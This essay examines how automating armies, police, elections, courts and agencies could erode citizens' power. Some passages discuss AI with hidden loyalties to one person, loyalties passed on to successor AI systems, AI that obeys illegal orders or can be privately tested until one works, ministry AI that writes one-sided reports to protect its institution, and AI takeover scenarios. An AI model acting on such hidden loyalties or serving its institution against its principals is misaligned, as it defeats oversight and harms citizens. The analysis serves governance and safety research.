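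Democracies did not start taking the vote away when they stopped needing conscripts, which suggests that it was not only a reward for military service. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds can still vote. The need for soldiers probably did more to win people the vote than it does to protect it now. Automated armies would therefore harm people who still live under dictatorships more than people who already have the vote, because dictators would never need to offer it in return for military service.

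### When soldiers refuse

Refusal matters most when a government orders its forces against its own people. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) compared all known major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. One reason they give is that peaceful campaigns are more likely to make soldiers and police change sides. Soldiers have a reason to shoot at armed rebels, but they may have relatives in a large peaceful crowd. Their later book links such shifts in loyalty to the number of people who take part.

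These figures don't measure how often refusal causes a campaign to succeed. Soldiers also change sides because they think the government is about to fall, in which case their refusal is partly a result of the campaign's success.

Soldiers also watch one another, which makes refusal very hard to predict. Suppose 100 soldiers face a crowd. The first will refuse to shoot whatever the others do, the second will refuse if one other has, the third if two others have, and so on. The first refusal sets off the second, and soon all 100 have refused. But if the second soldier waits for two refusals instead of one, nobody follows the first, and the other 99 shoot. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this mechanism in 1978, using a riot as his example. The possibility of refusal can protect people even when no soldier ever refuses, because a ruler who can't tell which of these armies he has may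 decide not to give the order.

Rulers have long tried to reduce the risk of mutiny by using soldiers with few ties to the protesters. Sharon Nepstad's *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013) compares Egypt, where the army abandoned President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, with Bahrain, where the security forces stayed loyal and the protests failed. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy had recruited many of its police and soldiers from Sunni communities abroad, while most of the protesters were Shia. Bahrain may be the best precedent for automated forces, because its ruler didn't have to recruit from the people he wanted to suppress.

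### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next day, they sent tanks into Moscow and announced that he was too ill to govern. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and rallied people against the coup.

That evening the deputy defence minister, Vladislav Achalov, ordered Pavel Grachev, commander of the airborne forces, to arrest Yeltsin and his inner circle. By Grachev's account in The Moscow Times (2011), he and all his deputies refused, although they knew they would face a military tribunal if the coup succeeded. He then phoned Viktor Karpukhin, commander of the KGB's elite Alpha unit, who agreed to hold back too. Grachev had also sent a battalion to the parliament. The plotters heard that it had "established control" over the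 building, while Grachev told Yeltsin it had come to protect him.

Muscovites brought food to the tank crews and put flowers in the gun muzzles, according to a participant's account published by the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Three young men died under armoured vehicles on the night of 20 August. The next day, Alpha refused to storm the White House and the coup collapsed (The Christian Science Monitor, *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later*). Ordinary soldiers also refused to fire on the demonstrators or disperse them (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *The August Coup*). Documents from the National Security Archive (2011) suggest that the resistance surprised the plotters.

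Grachev's story makes him look good, but he later testified that he had joined KGB officers in planning sessions on 5 and 16 August, so he may have been waiting to see who would win. Still, even an officer who only wants to be on the winning side can stop a coup, because he can stall, mislead both sides and change his mind. An automated unit that followed Achalov's orders would have tried to arrest Yeltsin that evening.

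In October 1993, tanks shelled the same building, this time on Yeltsin's orders. The defence minister who sent them was Grachev.

### What automation would change

A ruler doesn't need a fully automated army to escape this check. Suppose he needs a share *q* of the forces in the capital to obey him, and machines that always obey make up a share *a* of those forces. The share of his human soldiers who must still obey is

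(*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

If he needs 60% of the forces, the figures are as follows.

| Share of the forces that is automated | Share of human soldiers who must obey |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% |

Suppose a ruler needs 60% of his forces to obey him. If half of the forces are automated, he needs only a fifth of the remaining soldiers, and he can choose the most loyal. If 60% are automated, he needs no soldiers. This assumes that machines can replace soldiers one for one and run without human help. As long as people repair, arm and fuel the machines, those people keep some of the power that soldiers had. But they will probably be far fewer than the soldiers, and easier for the ruler to select and watch.

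Much repression happens without anyone firing a shot. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* says that most police work is patrol and paperwork. Software could issue traffic tickets and write reports, and a self-driving car could take a suspect to the station and check for outstanding warrants on the way. Police departments already use software to identify people and places they consider suspicious. The article also says that police may one day automate some use of force, since military tools often reach police departments later.

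These tools could have benefits, such as less unnecessary police violence, but they could also let a government act before a crowd forms. Suppose the delivery driver from the benefits office starts to organise a protest. Software flags his messages, suspends his driving licence and delays his housing support. He spends the week trying to get them back, the protest never happens, and no soldier has to decide whether to shoot. Von Knebel likewise expects AI surveillance to make revolts easier to prevent. He also mentions a possible counterweight: autonomous weapons may become widely available outside governments. That would give rulers more reason to fear their citizens, but it would also give citizens more reason to fear each other.

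Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar bring these concerns together in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, first in the coup and then in running the ministries and the economy. If AI could do that work, a handful of people, or perhaps one person, could seize power. The paper names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as possible plotters.

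They worry most about AI that is loyal to one person. A head of state might openly demand systems that obey him rather than the law. Or someone inside an AI company might hide such a loyalty in a system that the army then buys in good faith. If AI systems help build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on. A small group could also gain an advantage if only its members had access to the most capable AI.

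Grachev's career and his view of who would win gave him reasons to hesitate. AI truly loyal to one person would have no such reasons, and it would never tell a journalist what it had seen.

The argument is strong if AI becomes good enough to replace all these people. It is less certain that a state would put so much force under one person's control without other officials or rival agencies noticing in time. To make that harder, Davidson and his co-authors propose training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

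### How far armies have automated

In late 2026, armies and police forces still consist mostly of people, and no government could yet hold its capital with machines alone. Drones have caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, but people launch them and usually steer them, even when software guides the last part of the flight. Von Knebel thinks drones will reduce the need for soldiers but doesn't expect them to replace the whole military workforce soon.

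Policy would not necessarily stop a government from trying to use force without human soldiers. The 2023 version of the US military's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a human in the loop, because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to use a weapon that then selects its own targets. Senior officials must review most such weapons before the military develops and fields them, but the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

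The directive is mainly meant to prevent weapons from hitting unintended targets. It does much less to stop a commander who intends to hit the wrong people. Other laws forbid that, but until now their enforcement has relied partly on soldiers who might refuse. The Pentagon can revise the directive without asking Congress.

### Human forces are dangerous too

Soldiers stage coups as well as stop them. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Conscription doesn't seem to make coups less likely. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscript armies were no less likely than professional ones to overthrow a democracy. Argentina had conscription during its coups of 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped carry out Chile's coup in 1973.

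French conscripts helped defeat an officers' revolt against President Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s, but Ingesson and colleagues regard this as an exception. Conscripts may support a coup, and those who oppose it find it hard to organise inside an army that works well. Officers' attitudes probably matter more than those of conscripts.

A refusal can also fail to stop a crackdown. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and in early June the army, including his former troops, shot its way into the city. A court-martial later sent him to prison.

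Many people obey orders even when they can safely refuse. In July 1942, a German reserve police battalion was ordered to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland. Its commander told the older men they could step aside if they did not feel up to it. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning reports that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped aside at first. A machine that reliably refused such an order would have been far better than those policemen.

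### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose building AIs that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law, even when their principals order them to. They contrast these *law-following AIs* with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would get their principals into trouble.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a prisoner who insults a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. An AI also has no personal fear of prison or a lawsuit, so O'Keefe and colleagues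 want developers to build obedience to the law into it.

Proposals for law-following AI would impose legal duties directly on AI without giving it the rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a partial model for this in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities that are not legal persons. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that an AI agent should receive government power only after proof that it will obey the law even when someone tells it not to. The idea is still at an early stage, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls it only a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

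One alternative is to keep AI out of government altogether. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical, because citizens would miss out on better services and the government might need its own AI to supervise private AI systems. They also expect pressure from foreign rivals that are willing to use AI in government.

Copies of the same AI tend to make the same mistake, so they could be a worse check on a ruler than people are, even if each copy is much more reliable than a person. Suppose a ruler needs 60 of 100 army units to obey an illegal order. If the units are human and each independently has an even chance of obeying, he succeeds about 2.8% of the time. If the units are all copies of an AI that has only a 5% chance of obeying, and the copies all obey or all refuse, his chance rises to 5%, even though each unit is ten times less likely to obey.

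Human units are not independent either. If they all follow the first one, the ruler succeeds half the time, and the AI is much safer than the human army. Which is safer therefore depends on how closely soldiers follow one another. An army could also reduce the danger by using several AI systems from different developers.

A ruler could also test illegal orders in private on a copy of the AI. If he tries 20 versions of an order, and each has an independent 5% chance of working, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will work. He can't do this with a general, who would remember the first attempt. The AI would need to report such attempts to someone the ruler doesn't control, such as a court.

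### Who decides what is legal

The Moscow coup shows how hard it can be to know which orders are legal. Vice-President Gennady Yanayev claimed presidential power under an article of the Soviet constitution that applied when the president could not carry out his duties. Yeltsin declared the takeover unconstitutional. A law-following AI in Grachev's position would have had to decide that evening whether Gorbachev was really ill, while state television reported that he was.

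O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting AI rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might reach radical conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the AI to predict how a court would rule. The AI would have to ignore the chance of its principal bribing the judge or obtaining a pardon, since neither makes an act legal. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court, so the AI would have little to base its prediction on.

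Rulers can also interpret the law themselves. An American president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI that sometimes refuses to follow those interpretations. If judges had final authority over interpretation, a single district judge might change the behaviour of every government AI in the country, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges should hear such cases first.

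None of this helps much if the ruler controls the legislature and the courts. East German law allowed border guards to shoot people trying to escape to the West. After reunification, German courts convicted some of the guards, reasoning that such killings were too unjust for any statute to excuse. An AI that followed East German law would have fired. Developers could train AI to refuse such orders whatever the law says, but then they would be deciding which laws the AI may ignore.

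The ruler might also control the training. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run only AI agents that a public or private body has certified as law-following. That would stop an ordinary official from installing an AI henchman, but not a president who appoints the certifiers. A ruler who wants human soldiers to accept a new law has to persuade or replace them one by one, and some of them will remember the old law. If he controls the training of an automated army, a single update could change every unit on the same day.

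## What would become of elections, legislatures, courts and agencies

A ruler with an automated army could cancel elections, but he might keep them because they make his rule look lawful. Institutions could become formalities even without such a ruler, if AI gradually took over the work that people do in them.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a future in which people still vote and representatives still approve budgets, but AI systems make the choices that matter. Each time an institution bypasses human judgment because humans are slow, people get less practice, which makes it more sensible to bypass them again. In Sahoo's simulation, people permanently lose the ability to contest AI decisions within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they have formal ways to contest them. Nobody has measured how fast this would happen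 in a real government, so the simulation shows that the argument is coherent but can't be used to predict the timing.

### Elections

In elections, people stand as candidates, write programmes, campaign, count ballots and hand over power if they lose. AI could write the programmes, run the campaigns and advise the voters. It could also help with the old problem that voters must choose between parties' bundles of policies and can't pick the individual policies they like. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies AI delegates that would express a citizen's views on single policies.

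Voters already can't fully assess the programmes they choose among, so they often judge a government by its results. A delivery driver doesn't need to understand housing policy to notice that his payment is late, but he relies on auditors, journalists and opposition politicians to find out whether the pension fund is sound or the army's software is safe. If AI did their work too, and nobody could check it, he could still vote but would have little basis for deciding how.

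AI advisers could make voters better informed and elections less reliable at the same time. Suppose one of two programmes is better, and each of 10,001 voters has a 51% chance of recognising it. If they judge independently, their mistakes mostly cancel out and the majority picks the better programme about 98% of the time, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Now suppose they all follow the same AI adviser, which is right 90% of the time. Each voter is much better informed, but the majority is right only 90% of the time.

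Real voters don't judge independently either, since many watch the same news. If they share a mistake that leaves each with a 49% chance of being right, the majority picks the better programme only about 2% of the time. A good AI adviser would greatly improve those odds, but its owner would then have a great deal of power over the result.

### Legislatures

In Britain, specialist government lawyers write most bills, while members of parliament argue about them, bargain over amendments, question ministers and occasionally bring down a government. A legislature can therefore remain in control even when its members do not write the laws they pass.

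In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. It stopped the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, told the Associated Press that he had not changed a word, and that his colleagues would never have voted on it if he had told them where it came from.

Having AI write a short text about water meters did little harm, because any councillor could understand it. A 900-page tax bill is harder to understand, but today a member who doubts a clause can question the official who wrote it. If AI wrote the clause, the explanatory notes and the forecast of its effects, she could question the AI but might have no independent way to check its answer.

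AI could also decide what legislators vote on. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) suggests that an advanced system could generate proposals, rank them and collect feedback, which would leave less for elected representatives to do. Whoever controls the system would have a lot of power, even if every vote were freely cast.

Suppose a parliament has three equal blocs and can afford only one policy. The first bloc ranks higher housing support first, new homes second and a tax cut third. The second ranks new homes first, the tax cut second and housing support third. The third ranks the tax cut first, housing support second and new homes third. The order of the votes determines which policy wins.

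| First vote | Winner | Vote against the remaining policy | Policy adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing support or new homes | Housing support | Housing support or tax cut | Tax cut |
| New homes or tax cut | New homes | New homes or housing support | Housing support |
| Tax cut or housing support | Tax cut | Tax cut or new homes | New homes |

Preferences don't always form such a cycle, and party leaders already use the order of votes to their advantage. But members know who those leaders are and can replace them. An AI that knew every member's preferences could find the best order for whoever it works for much more reliably than party leaders can, and present it as a neutral schedule.

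### Courts

Judges establish what happened, decide what the law means and give reasons that the losing side can challenge. AI has started to do some of this work. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases that the parties argue only in writing. If both sides agree, the AI assesses their claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews.

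These are favourable cases for AI, since the parties have chosen it and nobody's liberty is at stake. Even so, a person who reviews a finished draft may miss something she would have noticed by writing it. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify their conclusion on paper and couldn't. An AI that can argue either side well would give the judge a convincing draft even if the conclusion were wrong.

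Courts also have to rule against governments. If the driver sues the housing ministry and the judge confirms the reasoning of a model that the ministry supplies, his hearing is not independent. English judges faced a similar problem when the monarch could dismiss them. The Independent explains that the Act of Settlement of 1701 let them keep their posts as long as they behaved well. An AI judge would need comparable protection against retraining, which a government could use to change its rulings without dismissing it.

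### Agencies

Officials apply general rules to particular people, and part of their skill is knowing when not to apply them. Bullock and his co-authors give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. This is illegal, but police officers often ignore it. Regulators could see the habit in the software, and it led to a recall in 2022. If governments enforced every law as completely, many rules that people now tolerate would become oppressive. Bullock and his co-authors also see a benefit, since complete enforcement would expose bad laws and push legislators to change them. This assumes that legislators would still notice the problems and be able to act.

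An agency without officials could still be flexible. American tax authorities audit many low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. Bullock and colleagues expect more capable AI to make allowances for small discrepancies and to handle the complicated returns of the rich. The driver might therefore get a more considerate decision from AI than from a tired caseworker. But if the ministry told the AI to stop making allowances, nobody in the agency would be left to object.

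### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier work explains why elites shared power. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that lasting freedom needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society strong enough to control the state. They call the state a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's book.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) presents the theory as a map, with society's power on the horizontal axis and the state's power on the vertical axis. China, where the state dominates society, lies above the corridor and has a *despotic Leviathan*. Somalia, where the state is barely present, lies below it and has an *absent Leviathan*. Britain lies inside it and has a *shackled Leviathan*. The corridor is narrowest where state and society are both weak, and widens as both grow stronger.

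Songhori asked four AI models to place twelve countries on the map, decade by decade. Chile left the corridor with the coup of 1973 and moved back towards it after 1990. The models' estimates of how state power changed had almost no correlation with an expert index, although that index covers only control of territory. The corridor is a useful way to think about the balance of power, but it cannot measure how close a country is to leaving it.

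Bullock and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push a country out of the corridor on either side. They define AGI as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. They examine its effects on individual decisions, then on organisations, and then on democracy as a whole.

For individual decisions, they think AI without general intelligence should act alone only on simple, repetitive tasks. AGI would be faster, cheaper and better at almost everything, so they conclude that good government would essentially require widespread automation, with officials supervising fleets of AI agents. But nobody can punish an AI the way they would punish an official, and a fault in one model could spread to every agency that uses it.

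A ministry might keep its posts and hierarchy and put an AI agent in each post, or it might replace them all with one large system that copies itself as the work requires. Either way, instructions from the top would reach the bottom with much less distortion. Bullock and colleagues see this as a benefit, because agencies would do what the legislature asked, and also as a danger, because control would pass to very few people unless someone deliberately designed the system to prevent it. The benefit is hard to separate from the danger, because software that reliably carries out a minister's public promises would also carry out his secret orders.

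For democracy as a whole, they imagine a "digital twin" that predicts a citizen's political views correctly 99% of the time and speaks for her when she is busy. Elected representatives might then mostly oversee the system that collects these views. But a 1% error rate can change a close result if the errors don't cancel out. If voters split 50.5% to 49.5% and the twins misreport 1% of all voters, all from the larger side, the smaller side wins.

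All these changes could make the state too strong for society. AI could also make private actors too strong for the state, because a government can regulate only what it can measure. Companies could use AI to build financial structures too complex for a tax inspector to follow, and billions of AI agents could carry out more transactions than any office could examine. The tax office would have AI too, so the result would depend partly on which side adopted it faster.

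Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that any state can keep up with autonomous AI. He argues that courts can't treat an autonomous AI's acts as either legal or illegal, since the AI is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. But a lorry is not a legal person either, and courts still deal with lorry accidents by holding the owner or driver responsible. Veitch is more persuasive about AI agents that run on decentralised networks and control their own money and computing power, because a court might be unable to find anyone to hold responsible.

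A country could also have both problems at once. Veitch quotes a senior executive of the software company Palantir, who said in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". A government that depended on one supplier like this could be very strong towards the driver but very weak towards the supplier. The map of the corridor does not show this difference, because both count as part of society.

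### How Australians stopped Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, ran from 2015 to 2019. It used simple software rather than AI, but it is one of the best-documented cases of people stopping an automated government programme.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The software compared the income people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

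Suppose the delivery driver had lived in Australia, earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. His yearly income of A$26,000, spread over 26 fortnights, averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would have assumed he earned that amount in each fortnight he was out of work, and billed him to repay benefits he was entitled to.

Officials previously checked about 20,000 suspicious cases a year by hand, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many people never received the letters because the department used old addresses.

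The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) gave these figures and also noted many documented deaths connected with the debts.

People noticed the problem before the scheme began and kept pointing it out.

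| When | Who raised the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers warned that averaging might not fit the law | The proposal reached Cabinet without the warning |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned of debts that did not exist | The department expanded the scheme |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Recipients, journalists and welfare groups | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
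| 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about its legality | Officials gave him misleading explanations, and his report endorsed the calculations |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | The department never had the advice finalised |
| 2019 | Two recipients took the government to court | The government stopped the practice in November |

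The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes how Taylor tried to warn her supervisor and the compliance help desk. Members of an administrative tribunal also cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but carried on with the rest. Carrying on was easier because the tribunal did not publish its decisions.

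In the first court case, the government recalculated the debt to zero in the hope of avoiding a ruling. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, for an opinion, and he advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In the second case the government conceded, and the court declared the debt invalid.

Correcting Robodebt took about five years from the first legal warning and almost three from the public outcry. Compensation is taking much longer. In June 2026 Beach approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, and the last payments are due in July 2028. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, while the package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

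AI that checked the legality of government programmes would probably have found the flaw in Robodebt in 2014, but the government's own lawyers found it then too. The department could ignore a warning far more easily than it could ignore a court. Stopping the scheme took recipients willing to sue, lawyers to represent them, a Solicitor-General who gave unwelcome advice and a judge whose orders the government would obey. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider the role of legal aid services when it decides their funding. It also recommended consulting frontline staff about new programmes, which an agency at the fourth stage of automation could not do because it would have no frontline staff.

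Robodebt also gives good reasons to want fewer people involved. Officials misled the Ombudsman and hid a legal warning from Cabinet, and an AI that refused to break the law might have stopped the scheme at the start. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated six people referred by the royal commission and heard from more than 40 witnesses. An AI's records could be more reliable than those witnesses' memories, if the department under investigation could not have edited the records.

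### The British monarchy as a precedent

Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, uses the British monarchy to show how people can keep formal authority after they lose effective control. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its history goes back to officials who collected customs duties for the king in the thirteenth century. Medieval kings had a large say in those duties and could spend the money, but Charles III has no such power. Kulveit thinks citizens could end up in the same position, with a state that collects and spends money in their name but largely ignores what they want.

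The British monarch still formally appoints the prime minister, dissolves parliament and approves laws, but Hazell and Morris (2019) write that the monarch has no effective discretion in any of this. The Institute for Government's *Future challenges for the monarchy* (2023) notes that parliament abolished the monarch's power to dissolve it and later restored that power. Restoring it did not make the monarch more powerful, because by convention he follows the prime minister's request.

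Critics reply that kings did not lose their power gradually or peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament, lost and was executed in 1649. James II fled in 1688 when William of Orange invaded, and Parliament then gave William the crown on condition that he accepted limits on it. The French executed Louis XVI in 1793. Later British kings gave up power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to kings who refused. On this reading, the equivalent would be that AI seizes a few countries by force and the others then surrender, which is much closer to an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

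The critics are right that the decisive period was the seventeenth century, to which Blackburn's *The Constitutional Role and Working of the Monarchy in the United Kingdom* also dates the supremacy of Parliament. But kings still had considerable power after that and lost it without another civil war. Queen Anne was the last monarch to veto a bill, in 1708, and William IV was the last to dismiss a government, in 1834. Fear may explain part of this, but Charles I's execution is unlikely to be the main reason Queen Victoria stayed within her role. The monarchy is therefore good evidence that authority can stay ceremonial for centuries, but it gives little reason to think that rulers lose control without a fight in the first place.

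The comparison also depends on the aims AI has or is given. Charles I ruled without Parliament for eleven years, until he needed money for a war against the Scots. His opponents could use his need for taxes against him because they had aims of their own. Citizens would depend on AI in much the same way, but AI that faithfully served them would have no reason to exploit their dependence. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the institution instead, which could give it a reason to exploit citizens' dependence as the king's opponents exploited his.

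Kings also gave up some power because writers persuaded them or the nobles around them. AI could likewise persuade voters to give up power, without any violence. If the arguments were good and voters could check them, giving it up might be a reasonable choice. Monarchs have lived comfortably since they lost power, but Parliament makes the laws on their funding, and a public with only a ceremonial role would also depend on others for its income.

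### Would AI's decisions be legitimate?

Even if AI governed well, people might have good reason to reject its authority. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), a paper about rule by algorithms, that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand the reasons for decisions. He argues that algorithms too complex to follow prevent both, so relying on them makes government less legitimate even if its decisions improve.

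Danaher's argument resembles a familiar objection to rule by experts. A doctor may know better than her neighbours what they should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to write the law on it. Danaher considers two solutions but is not confident in either. Banning such algorithms from public decisions would give up their benefits, and helping people understand them may not work for the most complex systems.

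People already accept parts of government they don't understand, and often do so knowingly. Few citizens could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and most don't think this makes the bank illegitimate. But economists outside the bank can examine its reasoning and argue with it, and there might be no human expert who could do the same with a sufficiently complex AI.

Another reply is that good results are enough. The philosopher Richard Arneson has long argued that democracy is justified only if it produces better results than the alternatives. If AI produced better results than democracy, his view would favour AI. Karl Popper's less demanding test, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), was whether people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. By that test, citizens need not understand an AI system as long as they can dismiss it.

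The power to dismiss an AI system is a strong safeguard if people can tell when to use it and have something to replace the system with. A country that has lost its caseworkers could only replace one AI with another. Robodebt suggests that even someone who cares only about good results has a reason to want decisions that people can understand. Its debt notices did not explain the calculation, so many people could not show that the result was wrong, and some paid money they did not owe.

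Public opinion varies by country. In 2021 IE University, in Madrid, asked people in eleven countries about giving some of their national parliament's seats to an AI. Across the European countries, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, but 69% of people in Britain were against. In China 75% were in favour, and in the United States 60% were against. The question was hypothetical, and some supporters may have been expressing contempt for politicians rather than trust in AI.

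In an experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), 572 people in Germany judged different ways of setting the European Union's budget. They considered the existing process the most democratic, but rated a process in which politicians worked with AI about as highly for the fairness of its procedure and the quality of its results. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. If this holds more widely, a government could win acceptance by keeping politicians in the process, even if they only approved what the AI recommended.

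Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) tested attitudes to AI judges in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Participants thought human judges were fairer, but the gap shrank if the AI held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. They seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they believed humans would be more accurate and thorough. That belief may not last as AI improves, so people could come to accept AI judges even if nobody has answered Danaher's objection.

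## Whether aligned AI would keep people in charge

People have kept some control over their governments partly because governments needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI reliably did what people intended, people might keep control of a government that no longer needed them. Researchers disagree about which people would be in charge, and for how long.

### Davidson's argument

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who warned about AI-enabled coups, accepts that people may earn no wages and do almost none of the work of government. But he doubts that everyone would lose power as a result.

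One reason aligned AI might keep people in charge is that people would still own the capital. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of companies, land and computers, and AI could invest it for them. If AI did earn wages, companies could copy it so cheaply that competition would push its wages down to roughly the cost of running it, leaving it little to save. Governments could also tax AI's income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

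Heads of government and company executives would also keep their formal authority. Truthful AI advisers could warn them if a policy was about to make them lose control, and they could then agree with their rivals to stop. Davidson thinks an agreement would be fairly easy, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they would compete with each other repeatedly.

This argument is much stronger for people at the top than for a delivery driver. Davidson notes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and the driver doesn't run a government ministry. Davidson therefore thinks the more likely danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power, either through a coup or because everyone else has become economically irrelevant.

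Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes his post as rough notes from a couple of days' work. David Krueger, who wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment with Jan Kulveit and others, objected that a danger can deserve attention without being the likeliest one. Davidson accepted the point. If the other dangers had a 30% chance, this one would still have a 3% chance.

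### Whom government AI would serve

Kulveit's main reply is that people who call government AI "aligned" need to say whom it is aligned to. If it serves the state in general, he expects officials to approve whatever it recommends, leaving no person with real power over it. If it serves one person, such as a president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

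Suppose a new housing minister has promised voters that he will close the ministry and give tenants cash instead. AI aligned with the minister would plan the closure, while AI aligned with the ministry might write accurate but one-sided reports about the risks and recommend a pilot scheme that ends after the next election. Human officials sometimes do this too, but the minister can usually find a few who agree with him.

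Davidson asks why AI would serve the state rather than the people who lead it, and why those people wouldn't notice and change its goals. He adds that if AI did serve the state, it should pursue the state's formal goals, which include protecting its people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, likewise expects the people who control organisations to be too savvy to hand control to an AI with its own mission.

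These are good objections if a leader chooses the AI's goals deliberately. But a ministry might train its AI to meet its performance targets, such as a shorter queue and a smaller budget. The AI would then serve the ministry's interests even though no minister had decided that it should. Kulveit also thinks leaders control their organisations less than Davidson and Greenblatt assume. In his view, a prime minister gets status and some power, and in return mostly does what the state requires.

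Kulveit's two possibilities leave out a third, in which the AI answers to several principals, as human officials in democracies already do. Parliament could set the AI's aims, a minister could give it instructions within those aims, and a court could overrule the minister. The driver would then have some protection from each of them, as long as they stayed independent of one another.

### Whether advice would be enough

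Truthful advisers help only if leaders listen to them. David Duvenaud, another co-author of the original paper, asks why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers today. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that very powerful people would never ask a capable AI whether they were about to lose control.

Davidson thinks advisers would be more likely to prevent an outright disaster than a slow loss of influence. A president will probably act on a warning that he is about to die, but may ignore one that people will have much less influence in eighty years than they could have had.

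An honest adviser may also be unable to help. Kulveit imagines someone who asks an AI whether society is losing control. The AI says it is, and that only a massive reform of government would help. It adds that it cannot advise on destabilising the government because that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead. The example is partly a joke, but the restrictions that stop AI from helping with a coup could also stop it from helping citizens resist a government that has made peaceful reform illegal.

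### Who shapes what people want

Davidson expects that people who have money will also keep control of culture. AI might produce most films, songs and news, but it would have to make what people are willing to pay for. If AI exploited some people, others would see them do badly and copy those who flourished instead.

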